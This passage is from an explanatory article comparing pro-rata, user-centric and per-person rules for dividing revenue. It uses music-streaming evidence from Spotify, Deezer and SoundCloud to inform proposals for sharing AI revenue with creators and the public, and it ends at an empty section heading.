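# Pro-rata, user-centric and per-person rules for sharing AI revenue

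## How a revenue pool is divided

A revenue pool is money that many people or companies have a claim to, and an allocation rule is the formula that turns their claims into payments. In the best-known case, music streaming, subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for unlimited listening, the service keeps a cut, and the musicians and their labels share the rest. E-book subscription libraries work in much the same way, as do collecting societies, which license many owners' songs or books together and split the fees among them. Some pools belong to the public. Alaska, for example, pays its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. None of these arrangements sells each song or book separately, so the formula, rather than a price, determines what each claimant receives. Two reasonable formulas applied to the same records can give most of the money to different people.

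Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Companies train their models on writing, images, music and code that other people made, and customers pay for the model as a whole, so no part of the revenue is visibly tied to any one work. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that the European Parliament is among the bodies that have called for payment to creators. Two groups have a claim, on different grounds. Contributors, the people whose work or data went into training, can each point to something specific. RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of ownership, words their complaint in its essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* as "this particular work of mine was used without payment". The general public can argue more broadly that society carries the risks of AI without sharing the gains. In *Sharing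 the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that developers also harvested "our conversations, our faces, our voices", and that everyone has an equal claim on the value of those. A bill from the US senator Bernie Sanders would tax AI companies to fund dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A rule that pays only by contribution would pay a novelist, who belongs to both groups, but would give nothing to a retired bus driver who never published anything and belongs only to the public.

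### Raising the money and dividing it

Every scheme has to settle where the money comes from, who is eligible for it, and what determines each recipient's share. People debating AI revenue often treat these as a single question, but answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, an agreement by AI companies to hand over 1% of their revenue wouldn't determine whether a given illustrator received a thousand dollars or nothing.

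*Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019), an early study of payments to people whose data trained a model, lists six design choices and describes funding as decoupled from the rest because it determines only how the money comes in. The same formula could divide money from a tax on technology companies or from a charge per unit of data. The music business also separates collection from distribution. In *'User-centric' revisited*, a 2019 discussion paper, Page and Safir, respectively Spotify's then director of economics and a former executive of two collecting societies, point out that collecting fees and distributing them happen at different times and differ in scope. A society may divide first-quarter revenue using performance records from the last quarter of the previous year.

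Open Future, a European digital-policy organisation, illustrates the three choices in its November 2026 proposal, *Sharing the Value of AI training*. Companies would pay a percentage of the revenue they earn in the EU from selling access to AI models. Creators, rights holders and stewards of public content, such as libraries, museums and public broadcasters, would be eligible. The stewards would receive a fixed share of the fund. The larger part would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed portion for authors and performers. Open Future leaves the sizes of these shares for discussion. Even after the sizes are set, dividing the creators' portion among individual creators would require another rule.

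A rule for dividing revenue can be based on use, ownership or membership in a group. Streaming services go by use. A settlement that pays the same amount for every book on a list goes by ownership. An equal dividend to residents goes by membership, and needs no record of what anyone made or played. AI revenue could also be divided by attribution, which means estimating how much a given work contributed to a model or to one of its answers. RadicalxChange describes an internal memo that circulated among the leadership of the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and proposed giving data producers equity in proportion to what they put in. That wording does not specify how to measure what someone put in, which could mean the number of works, their length, their quality or their measured effect on the model.

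The rule for dividing revenue can also determine which contributors stay in the pool. Luo and colleagues modelled a platform with two creators, one of higher quality than the other, and an AI system trained on the work of both. If the platform must split a fixed fraction of its AI revenue equally between them, the weaker creator loses all her direct sales but stays because her share covers her costs. If it instead weights payments by contribution to the AI's quality, the stronger creator receives more, and the weaker one may leave if her data adds little. The model is theoretical and has only two creators, so it can't be used to estimate the size of these effects in practice.

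### The pro-rata and user-centric formulas

Two formulas dominate the debate over how to divide subscription pools. Here, tᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber j used creator i's work during the month. On music services, a use normally means a play of at least thirty seconds.

The pro-rata rule gives each creator the same fraction of the pool as its fraction of all use:

Rᵢ = P × Tᵢ / T

Here Rᵢ is the payment to creator i, P is the pool, Tᵢ is the total number of times subscribers used creator i, and T is the total for all creators. A creator with 5% of the uses receives 5% of the money.

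The user-centric rule divides each subscriber's money separately and then adds up the results:

Rᵢ = p × Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ / Uⱼ)

Here p is the amount each subscriber adds to the pool, Uⱼ is the total number of times subscriber j used any creator, and Σⱼ sums over all subscribers. If half of a subscriber's listening goes to one band, that band receives half of the subscriber's money, whether they listened for ten minutes or all month.

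The formula fails for a subscriber who pays but uses nothing, because Uⱼ is then zero. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every user has some activity. A real service would need an extra rule for idle accounts, whereas under pro-rata their fees go into the common pool.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, identified exactly what distinguishes the two rules. Both rules rest on a popularity score with two mild properties. If every user plays one artist three times as often as another, the first artist's score is three times the second's. If a service combines its records from two countries, each artist's score is the sum of that artist's scores in the two countries. Among rules with these properties, pro-rata, which they say "equalizes" streams, is the only one that counts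 two subscribers equally for an artist whenever they play that artist equally often. The user-centric rule, which they say "equalizes" users, is the only one that gives every subscriber the same total influence over the scores.

### An example with three subscribers

Ann, Ben and Cam each pay $10 a month to a service with three creators, X, Y and Z. Ann uses X 80 times, Ben uses Y 10 times, and Cam uses Y 8 times and Z twice. A real service would keep a cut first; Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero say artists usually receive around 70% of subscription revenue. The example divides the whole $30 because a flat cut would reduce every payment by the same proportion under either formula.

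| Creator | Uses | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | $24.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Y | 18 | $5.40 | $18.00 | $10.00 |
| Z | 2 | $0.60 | $2.00 | $10.00 |

In the pro-rata column, $30 is divided equally among 100 uses, so each use earns 30 cents. In the user-centric column, all of Ann's $10 goes to X, all of Ben's goes to Y, and Cam's is split into $8 for Y and $2 for Z. Uses now earn different amounts, 12.5 cents for each of Ann's and $1 for each of Ben's and Cam's.

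*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) studies a weighted average of the two formulas, whose weights the platform can choose. With equal weights, X would receive $17, Y $11.70 and Z $1.30.

The equal split in the last column pays every creator the same amount, regardless of use. A per-person dividend is different because it goes to the public. If these six people were the entire population, a per-person dividend would pay each of them $5, including Ann, Ben and Cam.

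### Where the cross-subsidy arises

Ben pays $10, but under pro-rata his ten uses direct only $3 to the creator he listens to. The other $7 goes to X, whom he has never played. Cam's ten uses also direct $3, and the other $7 of his fee goes to X. Ann, who also pays $10, directs $24 to X. The extra $14 is the cross-subsidy, the part of light users' payments that goes to contributors used mainly by heavy users. In a 2018 *Hastings Law Journal* article, Dimont made this one of the main charges against pro-rata and argued for dividing each user's fee according to that user's own listening.

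Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero turn the complaint into a test. For any group of subscribers, all the creators they use should together receive at least what the group paid. Pro-rata fails this test when Ben and Cam pay a total of $20 and use only Y and Z, because Y and Z together receive $6. Under user-centric payment, Y and Z receive the full $20.

X supplied 80 of the 100 uses and could fairly object to a user-centric rule that pays it 12.5 cents per use and Y a dollar. Which complaint carries more weight depends on whether payment should be based on use or on where each subscriber's money goes. There is also a commercial argument for pro-rata's cross-subsidy. *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models subscribers who differ in how much they consume and how they spread it over artists. According to Bergantiños and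 Moreno-Ternero's summary of the results, artists whose listeners are mostly heavy users earn more under pro-rata, and a platform that pays user-centrically may not even be profitable if one artist is extremely popular with heavy users. An artist in X's position would have the most reason to leave such a platform, because its payment would fall from $24 to $10.

The cross-subsidy depends on some subscribers using the service more than others. If Ann had played X only ten times, each subscriber would have had ten uses and the two formulas would have produced identical payments. Page and Safir find that an artist under pro-rata will prefer the platform whose users stream that artist's music most, and has less reason to care what else they play. Under user-centric payment, an artist does better with listeners who have narrow tastes. Y receives $10 from Ben because he plays nothing else. If he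 also played another artist equally often, without playing Y any less, Y's income from him would halve.

### Concentration

Concentration is how much of the pool goes to a few recipients. The simplest measure is the top recipient's share, or the share of the top 1% or 10% when there are many recipients. In the example, X receives the largest share under pro-rata, at 80%, and Y receives the largest under user-centric payment, at 60%. Under an equal split, each recipient receives a third.

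User-centric payment does not necessarily spread money more widely. Suppose Ann had divided her 80 uses evenly among eight little-known creators while Ben and Cam listened only to Y. Y would then receive 20% of the pool under pro-rata and two thirds under the user-centric rule. The result depends on whether an audience's heavy users favour popular or little-known creators.

Economists often use the Gini index instead of top shares. It runs from 0, where everyone receives the same, to 100, where one recipient takes everything. The example scores 52 under pro-rata and 36 under user-centric payment. Vincent and colleagues simulated payments for AI training data on ten datasets and used the index to measure how unequal they were. They estimated how much the model's error would change without each record, and the inequality depended heavily on how they converted those estimates into money. When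 they paid nothing for records that made the model worse, some of the simulated payments reached a Gini index of around 80, about twice the figure for incomes in the United States. When they instead raised all the values by the same amount so that the lowest became zero, payments were nearly equal wherever each person had supplied a single record.

The results were different for product and business reviews, where one person can write many. Even with that gentler conversion, payments were highly unequal, almost exactly as unequal as under a flat sum per review. A small number of people had written much of the material, so paying the same amount for each item pays people very different amounts.

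### Gaming

Gaming means raising one's payment by changing what the rule measures without contributing more of value. Ghosh and colleagues define three forms of it for subscription platforms, including fake users and bribed users. Fake users are accounts that someone opens and pays for to play their own work. In 2024, US authorities charged a musician who, according to court documents, had made over $10 million with a network of such accounts. Bribed users are real subscribers who change what they play in return for money, such as a refund of their fee.

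Identity splitting, also called a Sybil attack, means registering as several contributors to collect more than one would. It gains nothing under pro-rata or user-centric payment, because Z's two uses still count as two however many names share them. Under an equal split, if Z registers a second time, the $30 divides into four parts of $7.50 and Z collects $15. Ghosh and colleagues describe equal payment regardless of use as resistant to manipulation, but exclude it because they hold that a creator nobody uses should receive nothing. Equal payment does resist fake and bribed users, since plays no longer affect anyone's income, but its resistance to splitting depends entirely on identity checks.

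Flooding a catalogue means uploading large numbers of cheap works to capture more of the pool. Rules that pay per work are the most exposed, but a large catalogue can also pick up stray plays under a rule that counts them. Generative AI has made the tactic much cheaper. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) argues that when a platform runs a fund to pay creators for training data but has no robust tool for detecting AI-generated material, it may encourage them to submit such material in bulk for a larger share, and so pollute the data it is paying for.

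## Spotify and the pro-rata pool

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, uses the pro-rata rule, but a subscriber's payment goes through several steps before it reaches musicians. Spotify says it pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, which comes from subscriptions and advertising. About four-fifths of that goes to the owners of recordings, and the rest to the owners of the underlying songs, through publishers and collecting societies. Spotify would keep about $3.33 of a $10 subscription and add about $5.33 to the recording pool and $1.33 to the publishing pool.

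Spotify applies the pro-rata formula to the recording pool separately for each country and month, so no stream has a fixed price. The commonly quoted "per-stream rates" are total payouts divided by total streams, so they fall when subscribers listen more and the pool stays the same size.

The money then goes to a rights holder. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* lists the usual recipients, including the major labels Sony, Warner and Universal, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Each pays its artists according to their contracts. Under a traditional contract the label typically keeps most of the money, while artists who use a distribution service can keep nearly all of it after fees, so for many musicians the contract matters more than the allocation rule. In the example from the first section, $16 of the $30 from Ann, Ben and Cam would go into the recording pool,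 and X's 80% of streams would earn $12.80. X would keep close to that amount with a distributor, but only $3.20 if a label paid X a quarter of it.

The size of the pool also depends on what counts as music revenue. Since March 2024, Spotify has reported 98% of its US subscriptions as bundles of music and other products, according to the *Music streaming royalty calculator* from the US law firm Manatt. Spotify attributes only 52% of the revenue from these bundles to music when it calculates mechanical royalties, which songwriters and publishers earn when a service reproduces their songs. An AI company could shrink a revenue-based pool in the same way by selling a model as part of a larger software package.

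### Payouts and concentration

Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, about half of it for music from independent artists and labels (Spotify, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) reports how many artists passed each royalty level. These figures combine recording and publishing royalties before labels, distributors and publishers take their share.

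| Royalties generated in 2025 | Artists | Growth in number since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 80 | 700% |
| Over $5 million | 230 | 360% |
| Over $1 million | 1,540 | 230% |
| Over $100,000 | 13,800 | 220% |
| Over $10,000 | 81,100 | 245% |
| Over $1,000 | 303,200 | 230% |

Spotify doesn't publish the share that goes to its top artists, but the table gives a minimum. If every artist earned only the lowest amount in their band, the 1,540 who passed $1 million would together have generated $2.86 billion, or about a quarter of all payouts. They are roughly 0.01% of the 13 million people who have uploaded a track.

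Spotify estimates that about 250,000 artists are professional or trying to be. More than 30% of them generated at least $10,000, compared with 0.62% of all uploaders. The figure for all uploaders exaggerates the odds against a working musician, because nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs.

As the pool grows, more artists cross any fixed dollar line even if everyone's share stays the same, so the fact that the number of artists above $10 million has risen fastest does not by itself show that the top share has grown. Comparing the same rank over time avoids this problem. The 100,000th-highest earner generated about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025. A Spotify executive put that rate of growth at three times the tenth-ranked artist's, which would mean that the relative gap between the two ranks has narrowed.

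Under pro-rata, a few artists receive much of the money when they receive much of the listening. Spotify says an artist with 1% of the streams played by 1% of listeners earns about $1 million a year. If those listeners play an average amount of music, the artist has one ten-thousandth of all streams, and one ten-thousandth of $11 billion is $1.1 million.

### Why a platform might prefer pro-rata

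The usual objection to this system is the cross-subsidy from light users. Alaei and colleagues compared pro-rata and user-centric rules when artists can refuse to take part. They expected to prove that pro-rata was bad for small artists, according to *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*, an account from the Fuqua School of Business at Duke University, where two of the four researchers work.

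The basic model has light and heavy subscribers. Heavy subscribers listen more and are willing to pay proportionally more for music. The platform charges everyone the same fee and chooses what fraction of its revenue to pay out. Each artist then compares the offered payment with what they could earn by selling directly to fans, and subscribers decide what to buy. The platform keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, so it prefers the rule that retains the artists it wants for the smallest payout.

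If all artists take part, the two payments to an artist are:

Pro-rata: β × P × (q₁λ₁a₁ + q₂λ₂a₂) / (q₁λ₁ + q₂λ₂)

User-centric: β × P × (q₁a₁ + q₂a₂)

Here P is total revenue and β is the fraction the platform pays out. Light users are a fraction q₁ of subscribers and listen an amount λ₁, while heavy users are a fraction q₂ and listen an amount λ₂. The artist's share of listening is a₁ among light users and a₂ among heavy users. Pro-rata weights each group by how much it listens, and user-centric payment weights it only by its number of subscribers. For the same β, an artist therefore earns more under pro-rata whenever a₂ is larger than a₁.

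A small example shows how this can affect everyone. Suppose a service has two artists, 40 light users and 60 heavy users, and each heavy user listens 15% more than a light user. The two groups have different favourite artists, and each group spends 85% of its listening on its favourite and the rest on the other. Light users would pay up to $10 each for the full catalogue and heavy users up to $11.50, so the service charges everyone $10 and collects $1,000. The heavy users' favourite could instead earn $586.50 by selling directly to those 60 fans for 85% of $11.50 each. The table shows what each artist would receive if the service passed on the entire $1,000.

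| Artist | Selling alone | Pro-rata | User-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' favourite | $586.50 | $593.12 | $570.00 |
| Light users' favourite | $340.00 | $406.88 | $430.00 |

User-centric payment appears better for the second artist, but the first would leave, since $570 is less than $586.50. This would happen even if the service kept no revenue. The second artist would then sell alone again for $340. Under pro-rata, both artists stay, the second earns more than she could alone, and the service can keep about $11.

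This is how the platform and the artists can all prefer pro-rata despite the cross-subsidy, though only in a fairly narrow range of cases. If the heavy users listened only 10% more, the service could retain both artists under either rule. If it paid no more than necessary, it would keep $42 under pro-rata and $16 under user-centric payment. The light users' favourite artist would receive about $397 under pro-rata and $423 under user-centric payment, so she would prefer the user-centric rule while the platform would prefer pro-rata.

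For this two-artist case, Alaei and colleagues prove that pro-rata is more profitable for the platform whenever heavy users are at least half of subscribers. User-centric payment is more profitable when light users are a large enough majority. Between those two ranges, the more profitable rule depends on how much more the heavy users listen. The two rules produce the same payments if the service charges by the amount used or charges each type of user a separate fee. The cross-subsidy comes from the flat fee, so it would matter for an AI chatbot sold by monthly subscription but not for access sold by the amount of text processed.

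### Quality and the lowest-paid artist

Changing the rule may also change the music artists make. *Pro-rata vs User-centric in the music streaming industry* (Lei, 2023) models artists who choose how much to invest in the quality of their songs. In the model, every subscriber likes a superstar, and some also like one specialist, such as a jazz or folk musician. Subscribers listen to each artist they like in proportion to the quality of that artist's music. With one superstar and one specialist, pro-rata leads both to produce higher-quality music than user-centric does, and it pays the specialist more.

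If the superstar and the specialist have equal costs and half of subscribers like the specialist, quality is about 78% higher under pro-rata. The specialist receives a third of the pool under pro-rata and a quarter under user-centric payment. Lei attributes the higher quality to competition, because under pro-rata an artist competes for a share of everyone's streams, while under user-centric payment a specialist competes only for their own fans' money. The result also holds with two identical specialists, provided the superstar's costs are no higher than theirs.

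The finding about the lowest-paid artist depends heavily on whose fans listen most. In Lei's model, a specialist's fans listen to the superstar as much as everyone else does and also listen to the specialist, so they are always the heaviest users. Pro-rata would favour the specialist in this model even if artists couldn't change the quality of their music. Critics of pro-rata usually have the opposite case in mind, in which heavy users mostly play stars. Lei's argument about incentives is more distinctive, but it relies on a few special cases and assumes that listeners respond to quality in the same way.

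### Contributors who cannot leave

Alaei and colleagues' case for pro-rata depends on artists being able to leave. When the set of artists is fixed, pro-rata hurts niche artists and benefits superstars, according to the Fuqua account. If neither artist in the example above could withdraw, the service could use either rule, and switching from user-centric payment to pro-rata would only transfer $23 from the light users' favourite to the heavy users' favourite. The service would also have no commercial reason to pay out almost everything it collected.

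An extension of the model covers a platform that already has some artists "locked in", for instance by contract, and is deciding whom to add. The platform then considers what the newcomers could earn elsewhere, but no longer what the locked-in artists could. People whose work an AI company has already used for training may be in a similar position. A band can remove its songs from Spotify, but a novelist who objects to the terms of an AI fund can't easily remove what a finished AI model has learned from her book.

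She could still withhold her next book, and a news publisher could refuse to license future articles. The argument from exit therefore applies better to new or regularly updated material than to old training data. Even then, it applies mainly to contributors with a good alternative. The artists in the example can get most of what their fans would pay by selling to them directly, while a little-known illustrator who withdrew from a licensing scheme might earn nothing from the same images elsewhere.

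Lei's argument has a similar limit, because it requires the payment to affect work that artists haven't made yet. It doesn't require anyone to leave, since he excludes decisions about whether to join on the ground that artists can work part-time. Paying for books already written can't improve them, though a rule that people expect to last could influence what they write next. For past training data, the choice between the rules is almost entirely about who deserves the money.

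### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams

Since April 2024, Spotify has excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months from the recording pool. It also requires a minimum number of different listeners, according to its *Track monetization eligibility*, and keeps that number secret so that uploaders can't aim for it. The rule still applies in 2026. It doesn't cover publishing royalties or change how much Spotify pays out in total.

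When Spotify announced the policy in November 2023, tens of millions of tracks had between 1 and 1,000 streams a year and earned an average of three cents a month each, or $40 million a year in total. Spotify argued that much of this money never reached the uploaders, because distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before a withdrawal and banks charge fees. Letting balances build up would be less harsh, but at three cents a month a single track would take more than five years to reach $2. An AI fund with millions of small claims would face the same problem.

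Tracks above the minimum account for 99.5% of streams, so giving them the royalties from the other 0.5% raises their recording royalties by about half a percent. For music that generated $100,000 in a year, four-fifths of it from recordings, the increase is about $400. The money is divided in proportion to streams, so the largest artists receive most of it.

The losses depend on how an artist's plays are spread across songs, because the test applies to each track separately. A musician with 100 songs that each get 900 streams a year earns no recording royalties from those 90,000 streams, while a musician with one song that gets 90,000 streams earns the full amount. TuneCore, a distributor, gives the example of a new track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second. The track earns royalties on the 500 but never on the 750, and it can later lose its eligibility.

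Unlike pro-rata and user-centric payment, the minimum also gives scores that don't add up across countries. A track with 600 streams in each of two countries would fail the test in each country but pass if the two were counted together. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) describes a threshold that avoids this problem by testing how often each user plays an artist. But that rule would ignore casual listeners and could exclude a song that a million people had each played once.

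Spotify expects the minimum to stop uploaders from collecting pennies on huge numbers of tracks, but Yu finds that a fairly low minimum either fails to deter fake streams or makes every artist worse off.

### Deezer's weights and cap

Deezer, a smaller French service, kept a common pool but stopped counting all streams equally. Universal Music Group and Deezer (2023) announced the "artist-centric" model in September 2023 and planned to introduce it in France by the end of the year. Streams count double for artists who have at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners. A stream also counts double if the listener sought out the song. Deezer now treats songs found on its own playlists as sought out, but not songs suggested by an algorithm. The two boosts multiply, so one stream can count four times as much as another. Deezer also planned to replace recordings of rain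 and other noise, which made up about 2% of streams, with its own versions that earn nothing from the pool.

The boost for established artists raises their pay only slightly but cuts other artists' pay sharply. Deezer found that 97% of uploaders accounted for only 2% of streams. If these are roughly the uploaders who fail the test, doubling the weight of all other streams cuts their pay by about half and raises qualifying artists' pay by about 1%. PYMNTS's *Universal Music and Deezer Deal to Raise Artist Payouts 10%* reported a much larger expected gain, most of which would have to come from other parts of the plan, such as removing noise and detecting more fraud. The cut-off also has a large effect on artists near it, since gaining a 500th listener can double the value of every stream that month.

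Giving active streams more weight could move more money. *Weighted Pro-Rata* (Gierens, 2026) puts "programmed" listening, from algorithmic and editorial playlists, at 40% of Spotify's streams and calculates that active streams could earn up to 67% more if programmed streams were paid nothing. If active streams counted double, they would earn 25% more and programmed ones 37.5% less. The case for weighting is that a platform's own promotion choices now affect who gets paid, but the platform would also decide which streams count as active.

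By contrast, Deezer caps each user's contribution at 1,000 streams a month. If someone plays 2,000 tracks, each counts as half a stream, and at 5,000 tracks, each counts as a fifth. Deezer had announced that every user's contribution would count as 1,000 streams "no matter what the actual amount is", which, taken literally, would give all subscribers equal influence and make the rule user-centric. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s ‘artist-centric’ model now has a new ‘user-centric’ element* established that the rule affects only users above 1,000. Deezer's chief executive at the time, quoted in RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes*, said that the average listener plays 600 tracks a month and that usage above 1,000 is "very prone to abuse". Some of that usage also comes from people who play music all day.

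The table applies scaled-down versions of these policies to the $30 pool from the first section. The minimum excludes creators with fewer than 10 uses, the boost doubles the weight of creators with at least 10, and the cap limits each subscriber to 20 uses. Amounts are rounded.

| Creator | Pro-rata | Minimum | Double weight | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $24.49 | $24.24 | $15.00 |
| Y | $5.40 | $5.51 | $5.45 | $13.50 |
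| Z | $0.60 | $0.00 | $0.30 | $1.50 |

The minimum and the boost both shift money from Z, mostly to X. The cap reduces X's payment by $9 because Ann's 80 uses now count as 20. Lowering the cap to 10 would make all three subscribers count equally, and the payments would match the user-centric ones. A platform can therefore set the cap to reach any point between the pro-rata and user-centric rules.

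*Deezer and SACEM introduce artist-centric payment model in France*, from the music distributor iMusician, still described the boosts and the limit on heavy users as current in 2026. Deezer has also worked with Sacem, the French collecting society for songwriters and publishers, to extend the model beyond recordings. The limit on heavy users takes money from the artists those users like most. This carries the risk that Alaei and colleagues identified, because artists with a good alternative would have more reason to leave.

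## SoundCloud and the evidence on user-centric payment

Deezer's cap makes its payment rule only partly user-centric. In April 2021, SoundCloud, a streaming service to which many musicians upload their own tracks, became the first major service to adopt a fully user-centric rule, though only for some of its artists. It calls the scheme "fan-powered royalties". Nearly 100,000 independent artists moved to the new rule at the start, while most artists on the platform stayed on pro-rata, according to Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud is about to revolutionize streaming payouts*. SoundCloud could run both calculations because the independent artists used it as their distributor. Artists needed a paid plan to take part, and the scheme didn't cover music delivered through outside distributors, according to Houghton's *Soundcloud shifts to ‘fan-powered’ royalties but artists must pay to get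 paid* (2021).

Music Week's *SoundCloud marks one year of user-centric royalties with Fan-Powered Friday* put the number of artists at 135,000 after a year. SoundCloud was still running the scheme in 2026 and still described it as being for independent artists who earn money directly through SoundCloud. *Indie Streamer Vocana Launches With Royalty Calculator* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Vocana, a service for independent music, opened in November 2026, also with user-centric payouts, and had 6.5 million artists at launch.

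### How SoundCloud computes a payment

SoundCloud's *Fan-powered Royalties* lists what goes into the calculation: the artist's share of a fan's monthly listening time, the number of ads the fan saw, the fan's type of subscription, and SoundCloud's own share of the revenue. In symbols, artist i receives:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ × (mᵢⱼ / Mⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the money listener j brings in after SoundCloud takes its share, mᵢⱼ is the time j spent on artist i, and Mⱼ is j's total listening time. Unlike the user-centric formula in the first section, this one allows listeners to bring in different amounts and uses minutes instead of plays. Suppose Ben, from the three-subscriber example, used the free version and brought in $1 from ads instead of $10. Creator Y would then receive $9 instead of $18, even though nobody's listening had changed.

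SoundCloud tells musicians that one fan who spends two hours a month on their music earns them more money than 20 listeners who each try a single song. This is a little misleading about what the formula rewards, because the result depends on how much else these people play. If the fan listens for 40 hours a month in total, the musician gets 5% of her money. If each of the 20 listens for ten hours a month and plays one three-minute song by the musician, the musician gets 0.5% of each person's money. Together, that equals 10% of one person's money, or twice what the fan brings in.

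Under its terms, SoundCloud (2025) counts a play only after 30 seconds and excludes recordings made entirely by AI. It promises artists 100% of the "net income" from the scheme, which is what remains after deductions that include sums due to other SoundCloud companies. You can't tell from that figure what fraction of a subscription reaches musicians.

SoundCloud sets no minimum number of streams, but its paid plan has a similar effect. The cheaper plan costs $39 a year and lets an artist earn from two tracks a month. SoundCloud estimates royalties at $0.0025 to $0.004 per stream, so an artist needs roughly 10,000 to 16,000 plays a year to recover the cost. A musician with 5,000 plays would earn at most $20. The plan also includes distribution to other services, so some musicians would buy it anyway.

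### What SoundCloud's artists earned

Cirisano, Gresham and Thakrar (2022) evaluated the scheme for the research firm MIDiA, at SoundCloud's request, in *Building a fan economy with Fan-Powered Royalties*. They compared what 118,000 artists earned between April 2021 and February 2022 with what pro-rata would have paid them. They found that 56% of the artists were better off under the new rule, as were 63% of those with 100 to 100,000 listeners.

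The report attributes these gains largely to "superfans", whom it defines as people who contribute more than 10 cents a month to an artist. On average, they made up 1.5% of an artist's interactions with fans but supplied 29% of the artist's income. Artists who gained from the new rule received 42% of their income from superfans, about three times the share for artists who lost.

This definition measures money rather than devotion. If a subscriber's fee leaves $5 a month for artists, she counts as a superfan of any artist who gets more than 2% of her listening. A free listener whose ads bring in 5 cents a month can't count as one, even if he plays only one artist. Some of what looks like a reward for loyalty may therefore be a reward for having listeners who pay.

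According to Music Week, SoundCloud itself reported a larger benefit, with independent artists earning 60% more on average than under pro-rata. But dividing a fixed pool differently can't raise the average payment. Either some of the money came from artists outside the scheme, or SoundCloud averaged each artist's percentage change. Averaging percentage changes can produce a large figure with no new money. In the example with three subscribers, moving to user-centric payment cuts X's income by 58% and raises Y's and Z's by 233% each. That is an average gain of 136%, although the total is still $30.

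A study of SoundCloud by Pro Musik, a German musicians' group, had results less favourable to user-centric payment. It covered 50,300 artist profiles and 1.5 million listeners in 18 countries between May and October 2022. According to Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric*, only 41.5% of artists would earn more under the user-centric rule than under pro-rata. Both gains and losses were often large.

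| Change in income under the user-centric rule | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Gain of 100% or more | 19% |
| Gain of 40% or more (includes the row above) | 29.3% |
| Loss of 40% or more (includes the row below) | 38.8% |
| Loss of 80% to 100% | 11% |

Many small artists lost money, but small artists as a group did not. The artists who gained at least 40% made up 29.3% of the sample and had 18.8% of the streams, so they averaged about a third fewer streams than the sample as a whole. They reached 25.4% of listeners, so they had more listeners per stream than other artists.

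MIDiA's 56% and Pro Musik's 41.5% may differ because they cover different months and countries, or because of the choice of artists. Everyone in MIDiA's sample had signed up for the scheme. Both percentages count artists rather than money, so an artist who gains a cent counts as much as one who gains $1,000.

### Simulations on other services

Cirisano and colleagues acknowledge that SoundCloud is unusual because fans and artists can interact on it directly. Studies of Spotify and Deezer are more relevant to what would happen if the main services switched to user-centric payment.

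A 2021 study by the Centre national de la musique, France's public body for music, found that under user-centric payment the ten most-played artists would receive 17.2% less on Deezer and 12.5% less on Spotify, according to Music Business Worldwide. They would still keep more than four-fifths of their income from each service.

Haampland and colleagues (2022) used six months of records from a leading French service, covering more than 140,000 users. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero give the total as 427 million streams, while the abstract of *Implementing a User-Centric Payment System in the Music Streaming Market*, a working paper that appears to use the same data, gives 436 million. Both totals work out to about 500 streams per user per month, enough to see how each person divides their listening. The researchers calculated every payment under both rules and found that the user-centric rule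 reduced the superstars' advantage and favoured music that listeners chose for themselves over music from curated playlists.

*Implementing a user-centric payment model in the music streaming market*, a related simulation, used 890 million streams from 154,505 users. In the published comparison, *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024) found that user-centric payment would shift money away mainly from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. They also tested the artist-centric approach that Deezer and Universal promoted, which did not significantly improve the pay of professional artists. That fits the rough calculation in the previous section, in which doubling the weight of established artists' streams raised their pay by about 1%.

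Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero also summarise a simulation that combined song data from Spotify with a survey of 3,326 people in Germany about their listening. The simulation had no access to a service's records. If its results are scaled up to all of Spotify, switching to user-centric payment would move nearly €170 million a year between genres. Hip-hop would lose about €109 million and electronic dance music €37 million, while rock would gain €66 million, metal €36 million and classical music €30 million.

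These genre totals probably understate how much individual artists would gain or lose. If one rock band gained €1 million and another lost €1 million, the total for rock would not change. The estimate assumes that listeners wherever Spotify operates have the same tastes and habits as Germans, and that people accurately remember how long they listened.

*Pro Rata and User Centric Distribution Models* (Muikku, 2017) reports the largest effect on top artists, but its data are the weakest. The study, done for four Finnish music organisations, covered Spotify's paying subscribers in Finland during March 2016. Spotify supplied more than eight million streams, from which a statistician drew a sample of 10,000 tracks by 4,493 artists. The top 0.4% of artists received 9.9% of the money under pro-rata and 5.6% under the user-centric rule, and none of them gained from the user-centric rule.

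The sample contains only 22,496 streams by 8,051 users, or fewer than three per user, but the calculation divides each user's whole monthly payment, about €7 after Spotify's cut, among those few streams. If a subscriber played 300 songs and only one of those plays is in the sample, the entire €7 goes to one artist, so the calculation can't reproduce how people spread their listening over a month. A second run with 50,000 tracks gave the same overall result, but a larger sample doesn't fix the problem unless it includes most of what each subscriber played. Muikku's finding agrees in direction with the French studies, but its size, a loss of more than 40%, deserves little weight.

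### Why the results differ

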